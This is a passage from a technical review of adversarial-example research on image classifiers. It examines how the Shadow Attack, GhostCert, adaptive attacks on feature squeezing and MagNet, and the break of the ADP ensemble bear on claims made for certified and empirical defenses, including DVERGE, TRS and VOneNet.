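The loss L is small when the classifier confidently gives the label ȳ, and the three λ values are weights. C grows with the average size of the change in each colour channel, which discourages large overall shifts in brightness or colour. TV (total variation) measures differences between neighbouring pixels of δ, which keeps the change smooth. Dissim penalizes differences between the changes to red, green and blue, because equal changes make a pixel lighter or darker without altering its colour balance. A simpler "1-channel" version applies one pattern to all three channels, which makes Dissim zero.

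These penalties are small for a slight darkening of a large area, but the darkening can have a large L2 norm because it changes so many pixels.

Against randomized smoothing, the attack averages the loss L over 400 noisy copies of the image. It searches for an image whose noisy copies nearly all receive the same wrong label, which gives it a large certified radius. On CIFAR-10, Ghiasi and colleagues tried every wrong label and kept the best result. On ImageNet they tried only ten, because attacking all 999 would have taken too much computation. The full version of the attack succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, and the 1-channel version succeeded on 98.5%. In one example, the classifier labeled an altered image of a black swan as a "hook".

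The table gives the mean certified radii. The last row is for a smoothed classifier that other researchers had trained on adversarial images to increase its radii.

| Data set | Noise σ | Natural images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
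| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images had larger radii on average across models and noise levels. This is true of every CIFAR-10 row, but on ImageNet the attacked images had clearly smaller radii at the two higher noise levels. The attack may have been weaker there because it tried only ten wrong labels.

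Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CROWN-IBP, a certified defense for L∞. The user chooses a budget ε, and the method calculates, layer by layer, how far any change within ε could move the network's outputs. It issues a certificate if the outputs cannot move far enough to change the label. The researchers attacked 34 CROWN-IBP networks on CIFAR-10, half built for ε = 2/255 and half for 8/255. They designed the attack both to cause a wrong label and to minimise the calculated movement.

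At 8/255, the networks gave a correct, certified label to about 28% of natural images and a wrong, certified label to about 33% of attacked ones. At 2/255, these shares were 42% to 46% and 46% to 50%, depending on network size. The paper's text gives roughly 15% for the attacked images at 2/255, which does not match its table. The networks certified far fewer attacked images when the attack was designed only to cause a wrong label. The paper's sample pictures all appear to come from the attacks on smoothing, so it is hard to judge how visible the changes to the CROWN-IBP images were.

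### Whether the attack broke the defenses

The Shadow Attack is not a break under Carlini and colleagues' rule, because its changes exceed the original image's certified radius. No attack that produces a certificate for a wrong label could stay within that radius. Every image within the original's certified radius gets the original label, and every image within the attacked image's radius gets the wrong one, so the two balls cannot overlap, and the distance between the two images must be at least the sum of their radii. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) shows a Shadow Attack on an ImageNet photograph with a certified radius of 0.40. The attacked version had a radius of 1.14, so the change had to be at least 1.54 long, and its actual length was 13.28.

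In their ICLR 2020 abstract, Ghiasi and colleagues describe their images as "outside of the certified radius", and in the paper they call the certificate "still technically correct". A break in the strict sense would be a differently labelled image inside the radius, which would require a mistake in the proof, a fault in the code or bad luck in the sampling.

The certificate on the attacked photograph is also correct. It rules out that the picture was made by changing a differently labelled one by less than 1.14, and the attacker made a larger change. The certificate is useful to a user who knows that attackers cannot make changes of 1.14 or more, because it shows that the classifier would have given the unaltered picture the same label. The attack works against a user who does not know of such a limit and takes a large radius as a sign that the label is right.

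On CIFAR-10, attacked images had larger certified radii on average than natural ones, so a filter that rejected images with small radii would probably remove more natural images than attacked ones. On ImageNet with σ at 0.5 or 1.0, the same filter would have helped against this particular attack.

Defenders can reply that a certificate does not guarantee a correct label. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues guarantees only that the prediction stays constant within the radius. They count an image towards certified accuracy only if its predicted label is correct, which they can check against the test set's true labels. A wrong label can also be certified without an attack, because any natural image that the base classifier consistently gets wrong under noise will receive a certificate. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025)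 gives the extreme case of a classifier that gives every input the same label with probability 0.75. Although this classifier is useless, the formula with σ = 0.5 certifies every possible image to a radius of 0.34.

This reply is right about the theorem, so "breaking" is the wrong word for what the Shadow Attack did. It is a weaker defense of how researchers describe certificates. Ghiasi and colleagues themselves introduce a certificate as a guarantee that the image "is not an ℓp-bounded adversarial example". A reader can easily overlook "ℓp-bounded" and conclude that nobody has tampered with the image.

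Cullen and colleagues' main complaint is that papers usually describe a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, when it actually bounds the distance to the nearest image that the model labels differently. If the input is already adversarial, that image may be a correctly labelled one. The usual description holds in academic tests, where researchers know the true labels, but those labels are unavailable to a deployed system. Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates may amount to "security theater" and lead users to neglect other protections. They also argue that only people with trusted access to the model should see certificates, because certificates can help attackers by showing where adversarial images cannot be.

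Cullen and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that a partial guarantee is still an improvement. They agree, but think the false confidence is likely to outweigh the gain. The second is that certification researchers write for technical readers who know the limits. Cullen and colleagues reply that less technical people will eventually rely on these systems. Both answers depend on how users interpret certificates. They call for research on that question but present none of their own, so the harm they describe is plausible but not demonstrated.

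A certified label can also be wrong inside the radius, for a reason unrelated to the Shadow Attack. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines small changes that alter what an image shows but not the model's prediction. If such an image lies within the certified radius, the model is guaranteed to misclassify it.

### Large changes that people may not notice

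Later descriptions of the attack mostly keep to the narrower claim. The 2020 survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* describes it as a perturbation "outside of the certification zone". Vo and colleagues use "Breaking" in their own title but state that their attack does not invalidate the certificates and call it a cautionary tale.

Their attack, GhostCert, also obtains large certified radii for wrong labels, but with smaller changes to the image. It finds the regions that matter most to the classifier, follows the outlines of objects there, and runs PGD only on those regions, with an L2 limit between 2 and 10. On the photograph with a certified radius of 0.40, GhostCert obtained a wrong label with a radius of 1.23 from a change of length 4. This change was less than a third as long as the Shadow Attack's 13.28, but still ten times the photograph's original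 certified radius. When Vo and colleagues attacked a single smoothed ImageNet network without choosing the wrong label in advance, the radii of GhostCert's images approached or exceeded those of the originals at every noise level. A filter based on radius would therefore offer less protection on ImageNet than the 2020 results suggested.

These changes are large mainly by comparison with the certificates. A change of length 13.28, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, alters each value by about 9 grey levels, close to the 8 that a common L∞ budget allows. Cullen and colleagues observe that current certificates are often too small to rule out even invisible changes. Like Sharma and Chen's L1 attack on MNIST, the attack is an argument against treating a norm as a measure of visibility, and the argument's strength depends on the evidence that people overlook the changes.

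There is little evidence that people would fail to notice the changes these attacks make to images. Ghiasi and colleagues show sample images, including nine randomly selected from CIFAR-10, but report no test with human viewers. Vo and colleagues asked paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether GhostCert or Shadow Attack images looked more natural. On average, 74% of the choices favoured GhostCert at its smallest perturbation limit, and between 58% and 69% did at the larger ones. Because both images in each comparison were altered, the result does not establish that participants would have noticed nothing wrong with either.

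## Feature squeezing: a detector tested only against weak attacks

Feature squeezing is a method for detecting attacked images. Unlike a certified defense, which attaches a radius to every answer, it did not specify how large a change it claimed to resist. Its inventors reported high detection rates against attackers who did not know about the detector. Two other groups then evaded it, mostly with larger changes, and the inventors replied to the first group that an attack with no limit on the size of the change proves little.

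### How the detector works

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) starts from the idea that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers exploit the excess. A squeezer is a simple operation that removes some of this detail. The detector runs the classifier on the original image and on squeezed copies. Squeezing barely changes the classifier's output for an ordinary image, but it often destroys an adversarial perturbation, which makes the outputs differ sharply.

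One squeezer reduces colour depth. To keep i bits per value, it multiplies each value by 2^i − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number, and divides by 2^i − 1 again. With one bit, every value becomes 0 or 1, with the cutoff at 0.5. In an example from Xu and colleagues' 2018 conference talk, an attacker raises a dark pixel from 0.012 to 0.312. Both values round to 0, so squeezing removes the change. The attacker also lowers a bright pixel from 0.951 to 0.351. This pixel now rounds to 0 instead of 1, so squeezing enlarges the change from 0.6 to 1. A change of only 0.3 can also survive if the starting value is close enough to the cutoff, as when a pixel is lowered from 0.571 to 0.271.

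The other squeezers smooth the image. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels in a small window around it, which removes isolated black or white dots. Non-local means replaces each patch with an average of similar patches from a wider area. Rounding works best against small changes to many pixels, and median smoothing against large changes to a few, so Xu and colleagues combined them.

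The classifier outputs a probability for each class. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities for the original image and those for a squeezed copy, which gives a score between 0 and 2. It flags the image if the highest score across all the squeezers exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold using a set of ordinary images, so that no more than 5% of them would be flagged.

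The threshold for MNIST was 0.0029, so even a tiny change in the classifier's prediction after squeezing flagged the image. The CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402 was very permissive. A classifier could be 95% sure of "truck" before squeezing and 40% sure afterwards, and the image would still pass with a score of 1.10.

### The original tests

Xu and colleagues ran eleven attacks on 100 images from each data set, except that they left out JSMA on ImageNet because it needed too much memory and DeepFool on MNIST because its images were unrecognisable. Two of the attacks had fixed budgets: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start. Most of the others were minimum-norm attacks, including versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack for three norms. Xu and colleagues say they tuned the attacks to produce high-confidence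 errors. According to Sharma and Chen's *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018), this meant a confidence margin κ of 10 on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The table shows the average size of the changes and the share of successful attacks that the combined detector caught. The Carlini-Wagner rows are for the L2 version of the attack, with the next class in numerical order as the target.

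| Data set | Attack | L∞ | L2 | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.302 | 5.91 | 100% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.302 | 4.76 | 98% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.656 | 2.87 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.016 | 0.86 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 0.008 | 0.37 | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.034 | 0.29 | 100% |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 0.008 | 3.01 | 43% |
| ImageNet | BIM | 0.004 | 1.41 | 64% |
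| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 0.019 | 0.67 | 92% |

The fixed budgets on colour images were very small. BIM could change each value by two grey levels on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. Even so, the detector missed many of these images. Across all attacks, it caught 98% of the successful adversarial images on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, but these averages don't show its poor results against FGSM and BIM.

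Xu and colleagues were surprised that their detector did worst against FGSM and BIM, two of the oldest attacks. They suspected that these attacks evaded detection because they make larger changes than the Carlini-Wagner attacks, while their squeezers are suited to small ones. If they were right, their results were evidence that a stronger attack would evade the detector.

Xu and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full access to the classifier but no knowledge of the detector, and they said that robustness against an attacker who adapts to the detector needed further work. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) attaches the same condition to the detection results. Xu and colleagues defined an adversarial example as one within some distance ε of the original, but they did not fix ε for the detector.

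### An attacker who knows about the detector

He, Wei and colleagues gave the attacker that knowledge in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), where they attacked an earlier version of feature squeezing. Its inventors had just reported, in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), that it detected Carlini-Wagner attacks with 98.8% accuracy on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10.

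Their attack searches for an image that the classifier gets wrong both before and after squeezing. It follows the classifier's gradients on the image and on a median-smoothed copy. Rounding leaves no useful gradient, so the attack only checks during the search whether the classifier's output on the rounded copy matches. It keeps an image only if the detector's score is below 0.3076, the threshold Xu and colleagues had found best on MNIST at the time.

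The attack succeeded on every image tested, so the detector caught none. The table gives the average L2 size of the changes needed to defeat each part of the defense and the whole defense.

| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.21 |
| Rounding (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.95 |
| 2 × 2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.21 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.60 |

Feature squeezing made the attacker's task harder, since the changes had to be about three times as long. He and colleagues cared more about whether the combination was much stronger than its best part, and found that it was not. They call the MNIST changes "still very small", which is doubtful because their length of 4.76 is more than half the typical distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. The CIFAR-10 result is much harder to dismiss, because a change of length 0.60, spread evenly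 over the image, moves each value by less than three grey levels.

On CIFAR-10, beating the combined detector apparently took less distortion than beating rounding alone, probably because the attack on rounding was flawed. An image that gets past the combination will normally fool the classifier after rounding too, so the smallest change that beats rounding alone should be no larger than 0.60 on average. The random restarts seem to have missed many of the smaller changes.

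### The defenders' reply

Xu and colleagues had shared their code with He and colleagues and received the attack in return. They responded in the final version of their paper by running the attack on their newer MNIST detector, whose threshold was about a hundred times stricter. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 68%. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong answer, its success rate was 44% for the next class and 24% for the class the model ranked least likely.

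Xu and colleagues mainly objected that even these rates do not measure robustness, because the attacker could change any pixel by any amount. The successful images had an average L∞ change of 0.79 to 0.89, and many looked unrecognisable or plainly suspicious. They therefore capped the changes at values of ε from 0 to 1 and plotted the success rate against ε. At ε = 0.3, which they call a reasonable limit in many papers, the success rate was 1% for the attack in which any wrong answer counts as a success and 0% for the other two.

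Xu and colleagues were right to ask for a limit, and their curve is more useful than a mere objection to the size of the perturbations. But the capped attack was weak. Its search minimised L2, which permits large changes to individual pixels, and they seem to have clipped those changes to ε afterwards (their released code, EvadeML-Zoo, has an option for capping perturbations in L∞). An attacker limited to 0.3 would search within that limit from the start, so the 1% is only a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve.

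A low rate is still plausible, because rounding erases most changes of 0.3 on MNIST. But Schott and colleagues tested a network with rounded pixels, and it got 36% of digits wrong at that budget. Attacks on the detector are harder than theirs because they must also make the classifier's answers agree across squeezed copies, so the detector's true rate could be anywhere from 1% to much higher.

Xu and colleagues also drew the rounding cutoff at random from a normal distribution around 0.5, which reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at once raised the rate to 47%, but the average L2 change rose from 2.80 to 3.63. None of these attacks had a limit on the size of the change.

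Xu and colleagues did not repeat the test on CIFAR-10, because they lacked a version of non-local means that the attack could use. Warren He and colleagues had attacked a CIFAR-10 detector without that squeezer, so they had not beaten the final detector either. In a footnote, Xu and colleagues call the CIFAR-10 results similar to those on MNIST. The success rates were similar, but the changes to the CIFAR-10 images were about an eighth as large, and an objection about unrecognisable digits does not apply to those images.

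### More confidence is not a larger budget

Sharma and Chen attacked the final detectors for MNIST and CIFAR-10 without using any knowledge of them. They only raised the settings of existing attacks. For BIM, they raised ε from the original 0.3 on MNIST and 0.008 on CIFAR-10. For the Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD, their own variant of it with an L1 term, they raised κ from 10.

The table shows some of Sharma and Chen's results on 100 images per data set when any wrong answer counted as a success. "Evaded" is the share of attacks that got past the detector. They list average perturbation sizes even where no image got past the detector, so the averages must include images that it caught.

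| Data set | Attack | Setting | Evaded | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | κ = 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 0.57 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | κ = 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.83 |
| MNIST | EAD | κ = 10 | 24% | 2.29 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | EAD | κ = 30 | 95% | 3.26 | 0.96 |
| MNIST | BIM | ε = 0.9 | 100% | 10.17 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | κ = 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | κ = 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.073 |
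| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | κ = 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD | κ = 10 | 46% | 0.38 | 0.079 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD | κ = 50 | 94% | 1.55 | 0.206 |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | ε = 0.07 | 100% | 1.83 | 0.070 |

The BIM result on MNIST does not count as a break, because a budget of 0.9 is enough to erase any digit. Sharma and Chen concede that those images are clearly distorted. On CIFAR-10, BIM needed a budget of 0.07, or about 18 grey levels. Sharma and Chen tried 0.04 first but report the success rate only for 0.07, so their results do not show how many images would have evaded the detector at 8/255.

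Raising ε increases the perturbation budget, whereas raising κ requires the classifier to be more confident in the wrong answer. The detector depends on attackers keeping κ low. Squeezing an image that is just across the boundary between two classes is likely to return it to its original class, much as such an image often fails to transfer to another network. An image well inside the wrong class stays there after squeezing, so the predictions before and after match and the detector misses the attack.

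Higher confidence requires more distortion. The average L2 change of the Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 grew fivefold between κ = 10 and κ = 50. A defender may fairly object that an L2 change of 1.42 is too large, but not that a margin of 50 is too high, because κ does not limit how much the image changes. κ also has no fixed scale, since doubling all of a network's raw scores doubles an image's margin without changing its label. To test high confidence within a budget, an evaluator can raise κ and count every image that exceeds the budget as a failed attack.

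Xu and colleagues, who invented the detector, had run the Carlini-Wagner attack only with a chosen wrong answer, and the detector caught all of its successes on CIFAR-10. Sharma and Chen also got nothing past the detector that way at κ = 10. When they accepted any wrong answer, which is easier to achieve, 32% got through at the same κ, and the average change was slightly smaller than in the original tests in both L2 and L∞.

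### The L1 attack on MagNet

MagNet, a defense by Meng and Chen, resembles feature squeezing with a learned squeezer. It passes each image through an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images. MagNet rejects an image that differs too much from its rebuilt copy, and may also compare the classifier's outputs for the two. If the image passes, the classifier labels the copy. Xu and colleagues compared the defenses on their own attack images at equal false-alarm rates. MagNet detected 96% of the successful attacks on MNIST, against 79% for feature squeezing, and 50% on CIFAR-10, against 62%.

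Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017). Their attacker trains a copy of the defense, makes adversarial images against it and transfers them. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, showed that an attacker who has never heard of MagNet can also succeed. They attacked only the bare classifier, with 1,000 images from each data set. The best Carlini-Wagner setting got 10% past MagNet on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10. EAD got 90% and 80% past it, with average L2 changes of 2.80 and 0.81. (On MNIST, most of their L1 figures for EAD are smaller than their L2 figures for the same images, which is impossible for the norms as defined, so those L1 figures are no guide to size.)

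MagNet did worst at middling values of κ, around 10 to 20 on MNIST. At lower values, rebuilding the image repaired the damage, and at higher values the changes were large enough to trigger its detector. Testing only one high value of κ would therefore have made MagNet look stronger than it was, just as testing only κ = 10 did for feature squeezing.

Lu and colleagues could not reproduce the original MagNet paper's results and had to train their own version, so that version may account for part of the weakness. When they tried to strengthen it with a larger autoencoder and two extra detectors on MNIST, EAD's best success rate fell to 66%. On CIFAR-10, the larger autoencoder raised EAD's best success rate to 94%.

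### What size is fair when nobody set one

The defense's own tests are a sensible basis for a limit on perturbation size. If Xu and colleagues count a perturbation of a certain size as an attack when their detector catches it, they can hardly rule out that size when the detector fails. On MNIST, their L2 Carlini-Wagner images had an average L∞ change of 0.66 to 0.73, and some of their other attacks changed pixels by nearly the full range. An L∞ cap of 0.3 would exclude most of those images as well. When Xu and colleagues reran He and colleagues' attack, the images that fooled the model into any wrong answer had an average L2 change of 2.80, slightly below the 2.87 in their own tests. That average covers only the digits on which the attack succeeded, probably the easier ones, but it doesn't suggest that the attack made unusually large changes.

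Another way to choose a perturbation budget is to follow convention, which is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Both are L∞ limits, which help some defenses more than others. For example, a detector that rounds pixel values at 0.5 benefits more than most when no pixel may change by more than 0.3.

Sharma and Chen propose a third standard, testing with the strongest attack whose images still look like the originals. This comes closest to what a budget is for. But they applied it by looking at sample pictures themselves, and when Xu and colleagues looked at pictures from a different attack, they saw unrecognisable digits. Because the attacks differed, both judgements may be right, but neither group asked anyone else to read the digits.

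The defenders' argument is plausible for MNIST, though their capped attack was too weak to prove it. Their argument is much weaker for CIFAR-10, because a third of Sharma and Chen's simplest attacks succeeded with changes no larger than those in the original tests. A plot of attack success against perturbation size would have been most useful for CIFAR-10, but neither side published one.

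## Ensemble diversity and VOneNet: headline results at very small budgets

Feature squeezing had no stated budget, so each side could choose one that suited it. The papers on two later defenses did state budgets, though not in their abstracts, and the budgets were very small. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained several networks together and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.01, about a third of the customary 8/255. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, put a model of the monkey primary visual cortex in front of an ImageNet classifier and tested it at budgets as low as 1/1020, a quarter of a grey level.

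### Training networks to disagree about wrong answers

An ensemble classifies an image by averaging the probabilities that several networks give to each class. Averaging alone offers little protection, because an image that fools one network often fools others trained on the same data. Pang and colleagues wanted networks that all rank the right class first but differ in which wrong class they rank second.

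Their method, ADP ("adaptive diversity promoting"), trains all the networks at once to minimise

sum of the networks' losses − α · H − β · log(D)

The losses are the same as in ordinary training, and H is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which grows as the ensemble spreads its probability over more classes. D measures diversity. Each network's probabilities for the wrong classes form a vector, which is scaled to length 1, and D is the square of the volume that these vectors span. For two networks, D is 0 if they divide their probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions and 1 if they give probability to entirely different wrong classes.

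Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity term achieves nothing without the entropy term, because the best solution would then give the right class a probability of 100%, leaving none to spread across the wrong classes. They set α to 2 and β to 0.5 and mostly used three networks. With these settings and ten classes, their formulas give an ideal output in which each network assigns about 59% to the right class and about 14% to each of three wrong classes, to which the other two networks assign 0%. When the outputs are averaged, every wrong class gets less than 5%. An attacker who pushes one network towards "cat" should therefore get little help from the others.

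The ADP ensemble misclassified 6.56% of clean CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 6.78% for an ordinary ensemble. The table gives the accuracies that Pang and colleagues reported under PGD.

| Data set | L∞ budget | Grey levels | Ordinary ensemble | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 25.5 | 50.7% | 82.8% |
| MNIST | 0.15 | 38.3 | 6.3% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 2.6 | 23.4% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 5.1 | 6.6% | 30.4% |
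| CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 1.3 | 26.6% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 2.6 | 11.7% | 18.3% |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The MNIST budgets are at most half the usual 0.3. Pang and colleagues call their settings "representative" without explaining the choice. On CIFAR-10 they did test the ensemble at one budget above 8/255, 0.04, but only with the one-step attack FGSM, which reduced accuracy to 46.2%.

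The two CIFAR-10 figures suggest that accuracy would be low at larger budgets. It falls by 18 points between 0.01 and 0.02, and a straight line through the two points would reach about 10% at 8/255. Pang and colleagues concede that neither their method nor any existing defense can avoid errors under larger perturbations, and they propose using D to detect attacked images instead.

### A break inside the budget of 0.01

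In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defenses, each under the threat model for which robustness had been claimed. For ADP, they used Pang and colleagues' released networks and the smaller CIFAR-10 budget, 0.01. They saw nothing in the training objective that would hide the gradients, so they suspected that the original attacks had stopped too early.

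Pang and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps of ε/10, so no pixel value could move further than ε in total. The permitted range is 2ε wide, from ε below the original value to ε above it, and PGD starts at a random point in it. A value that starts near the bottom can get only about halfway to the top. BIM starts from the original image, so ten steps are just enough to reach either end. This probably explains why BIM tended to do more damage than PGD, an oddity that Tramèr and colleagues noticed in the results.

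The table shows how accuracy fell as Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack, always at ε = 0.01.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD as first run, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel-Bethge attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The same attack, repeated a few times | 0% |

Like the Boundary Attack, the Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an image that the ensemble already misclassifies and works back towards the original. It did not exist when Pang and colleagues published, but PGD did, and running PGD for longer would have removed all but 7 of the 48 points.

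Tramèr and colleagues also found it suspicious that ADP appeared to beat adversarial training at ε = 0.02, with 30.4% against 27.8%. These two numbers come from different attacks. ADP scored lower than the adversarially trained ensemble under PGD (30.4% against 32.8%) and higher under BIM (31.0% against 27.8%). The suspicion was still reasonable, since ADP roughly matched adversarial training without using any attacked images in training.

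This was a break in the strict sense, and the small budget makes it more damaging. The attacker could change each pixel by less than three grey levels and still fooled the ensemble on every image. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so it must also be zero at 8/255, where Pang and colleagues had made no claim. Twelve of the thirteen groups whose defenses Tramèr and colleagues attacked replied and confirmed the results.

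Claiming robustness at the usual budget did not guarantee better testing. Another ensemble in the same study, built on error-correcting codes, had a reported accuracy of 57% at 0.031, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to under 5%. Its inventors had plotted accuracy against the budget and taken the falling curve as evidence against gradient masking. But the curve still showed nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image solid grey and so limits any classifier to 10%.

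### Later ensembles

Two well-known successors to ADP kept the idea of diversity but changed how the networks should differ. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, argued that networks that give different wrong answers can still share weaknesses. Their method picks two training images, say a dog and a truck, and changes the truck image slightly until one network's internal response to it resembles its response to the dog. That network then tends to classify the image as a dog, though it still looks like a truck. The other networks learn to label it "truck". Each network therefore trains on images that exploit the other networks' weaknesses rather than its own.

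DVERGE is mainly meant to stop transfer attacks from substitute networks. Yang and colleagues justify this by noting that real applications often hide a model's parameters from users. They measured transfer between the ensemble's own members using a perturbation budget of 0.03, which they equate with 8/255 and call the standard budget for CIFAR-10. With DVERGE, 3% to 6% of the images that fooled one network also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP.

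They also plotted accuracy over a wide range of budgets, for transfer attacks and for attackers with full access. The transfer test was severe, since an image counted as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 attacked versions of it correctly. DVERGE did better than the earlier ensembles in both settings. But Yang and colleagues describe its robustness to full-access attacks as "still quite low", which they expected because the training spreads weaknesses across the ensemble's models without removing them. Combining DVERGE with adversarial training at 8/255 gave lower accuracy under large full-access attacks than adversarial training alone.

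*TRS* (2021) returned to ADP's budgets. For each pair of networks, it adds two penalties to the training loss. The first is the absolute cosine of the angle between the networks' loss gradients, which is zero when the direction that most increases one network's loss is at right angles to the direction that most increases the other's. The second is the largest gradient length that PGD can find near the training image. Penalizing this length makes the networks smoother, so a small change to the image has less effect on the loss.

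The table compares the three methods on CIFAR-10, using the results in *TRS*. PGD ran for 50 steps.

| Ensemble | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

ADP's 9.0% is close to the 10% that Tramèr and colleagues reached with PGD alone. Under FGSM, ADP scores well above TRS, so an evaluation using only this one-step attack would have ranked ADP, the worst of the three defenses, above TRS, the best.

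*TRS* reports these PGD attacks only up to a budget of 0.02, but accuracy at 8/255 (about 0.031) can't be higher than at 0.02. These versions of DVERGE and TRS would therefore score at most 10.5% and 15.1% at 8/255, and probably much less. *TRS* claims in its abstract that the method beats all its rivals "significantly", but gives no budget there. The method does beat them under PGD, but it misclassifies about five in six images at 0.02.

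*TRS* also reports a test relevant to all these ensembles, which rely on diversity for robustness. A version trained only to keep the gradients at right angles had 0.0% accuracy under PGD at 0.01. Adding a simple penalty on gradient length raised this to 15.7%, and searching for the worst gradient nearby raised it to 50.5%. In this test, gradient diversity without smoothness gave no measurable robustness. The search also makes TRS more like adversarial training than like ADP.

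### A model of the visual cortex in front of a classifier

Dapello and colleagues measured how well 30 networks trained on ImageNet could each predict the responses of 102 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaque monkeys. V1 is an early stage of the brain's visual processing. Networks that predicted the responses better also kept more of their accuracy under weak adversarial attacks, with a correlation of 0.85.

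They therefore built a front end that imitates V1 and called networks that contain it VOneNets. The front end first applies 512 Gabor filters, each responding to stripes of a particular width and orientation in a small part of the image. The filters are fixed, with settings drawn at random from measurements of real neurons. Half the outputs imitate "simple cells", which pass on positive responses and set negative ones to zero. The other half imitate "complex cells", which combine two filters a quarter of a stripe cycle apart, so that the exact position of the stripes matters less.

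Finally, the front end adds random noise to each output, with a variance equal to that output, because the firing of real neurons varies in roughly this way. The rest of the network is an ordinary classifier, such as ResNet50, trained normally on clean images.

Dapello and colleagues attacked VOneNet with PGD in three norms, using a low and a high budget in each. The table lists these budgets and VOneNet's accuracy with a ResNet50 behind the front end. The third column shows how much each value in a 224 × 224 colour image would change if the attacker spread the budget evenly.

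| Norm | Budget | Grey levels per value | VOneNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1/1020 | 0.25 | 61.9% |
| L∞ | 1/255 | 1 | 30.3% |
| L2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 65.3% |
| L2 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 44.3% |
| L1 | 40 | 0.07 | 64.2% |
| L1 | 160 | 0.27 | 40.4% |

VOneNet averaged 51.1% accuracy over the six attacks, compared with 16.4% for a plain ResNet50. At an L∞ budget of 1/255, the plain network's accuracy was only 0.8%. VOneNet's front end lowered accuracy on clean images from 75.6% to 71.7%.

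Removing the noise lowered VOneNet's average accuracy under attack by 30.6 points, nearly all of the 34.7 it had gained over the plain network. Random noise can make a defense look stronger than it is, because it makes the attacker's gradients unreliable. To account for this, Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step of PGD. When they switched the noise off in a network trained with it, the network kept more than half of its gain. Training with noise had apparently made the later layers depend less on small details.

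Dapello and colleagues searched harder for a strong attack on VOneNet than Pang and colleagues had on ADP. On 500 images at a budget of 1/255, they varied the step size and averaged up to 128 gradients per step, which lowered accuracy from 29% to 26%. Running 1,000 steps instead of 64 lowered it by only about another half a percentage point. The defenders ran these tests themselves, but the tests do address the overly short search that undid ADP.

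### Changes smaller than one grey level

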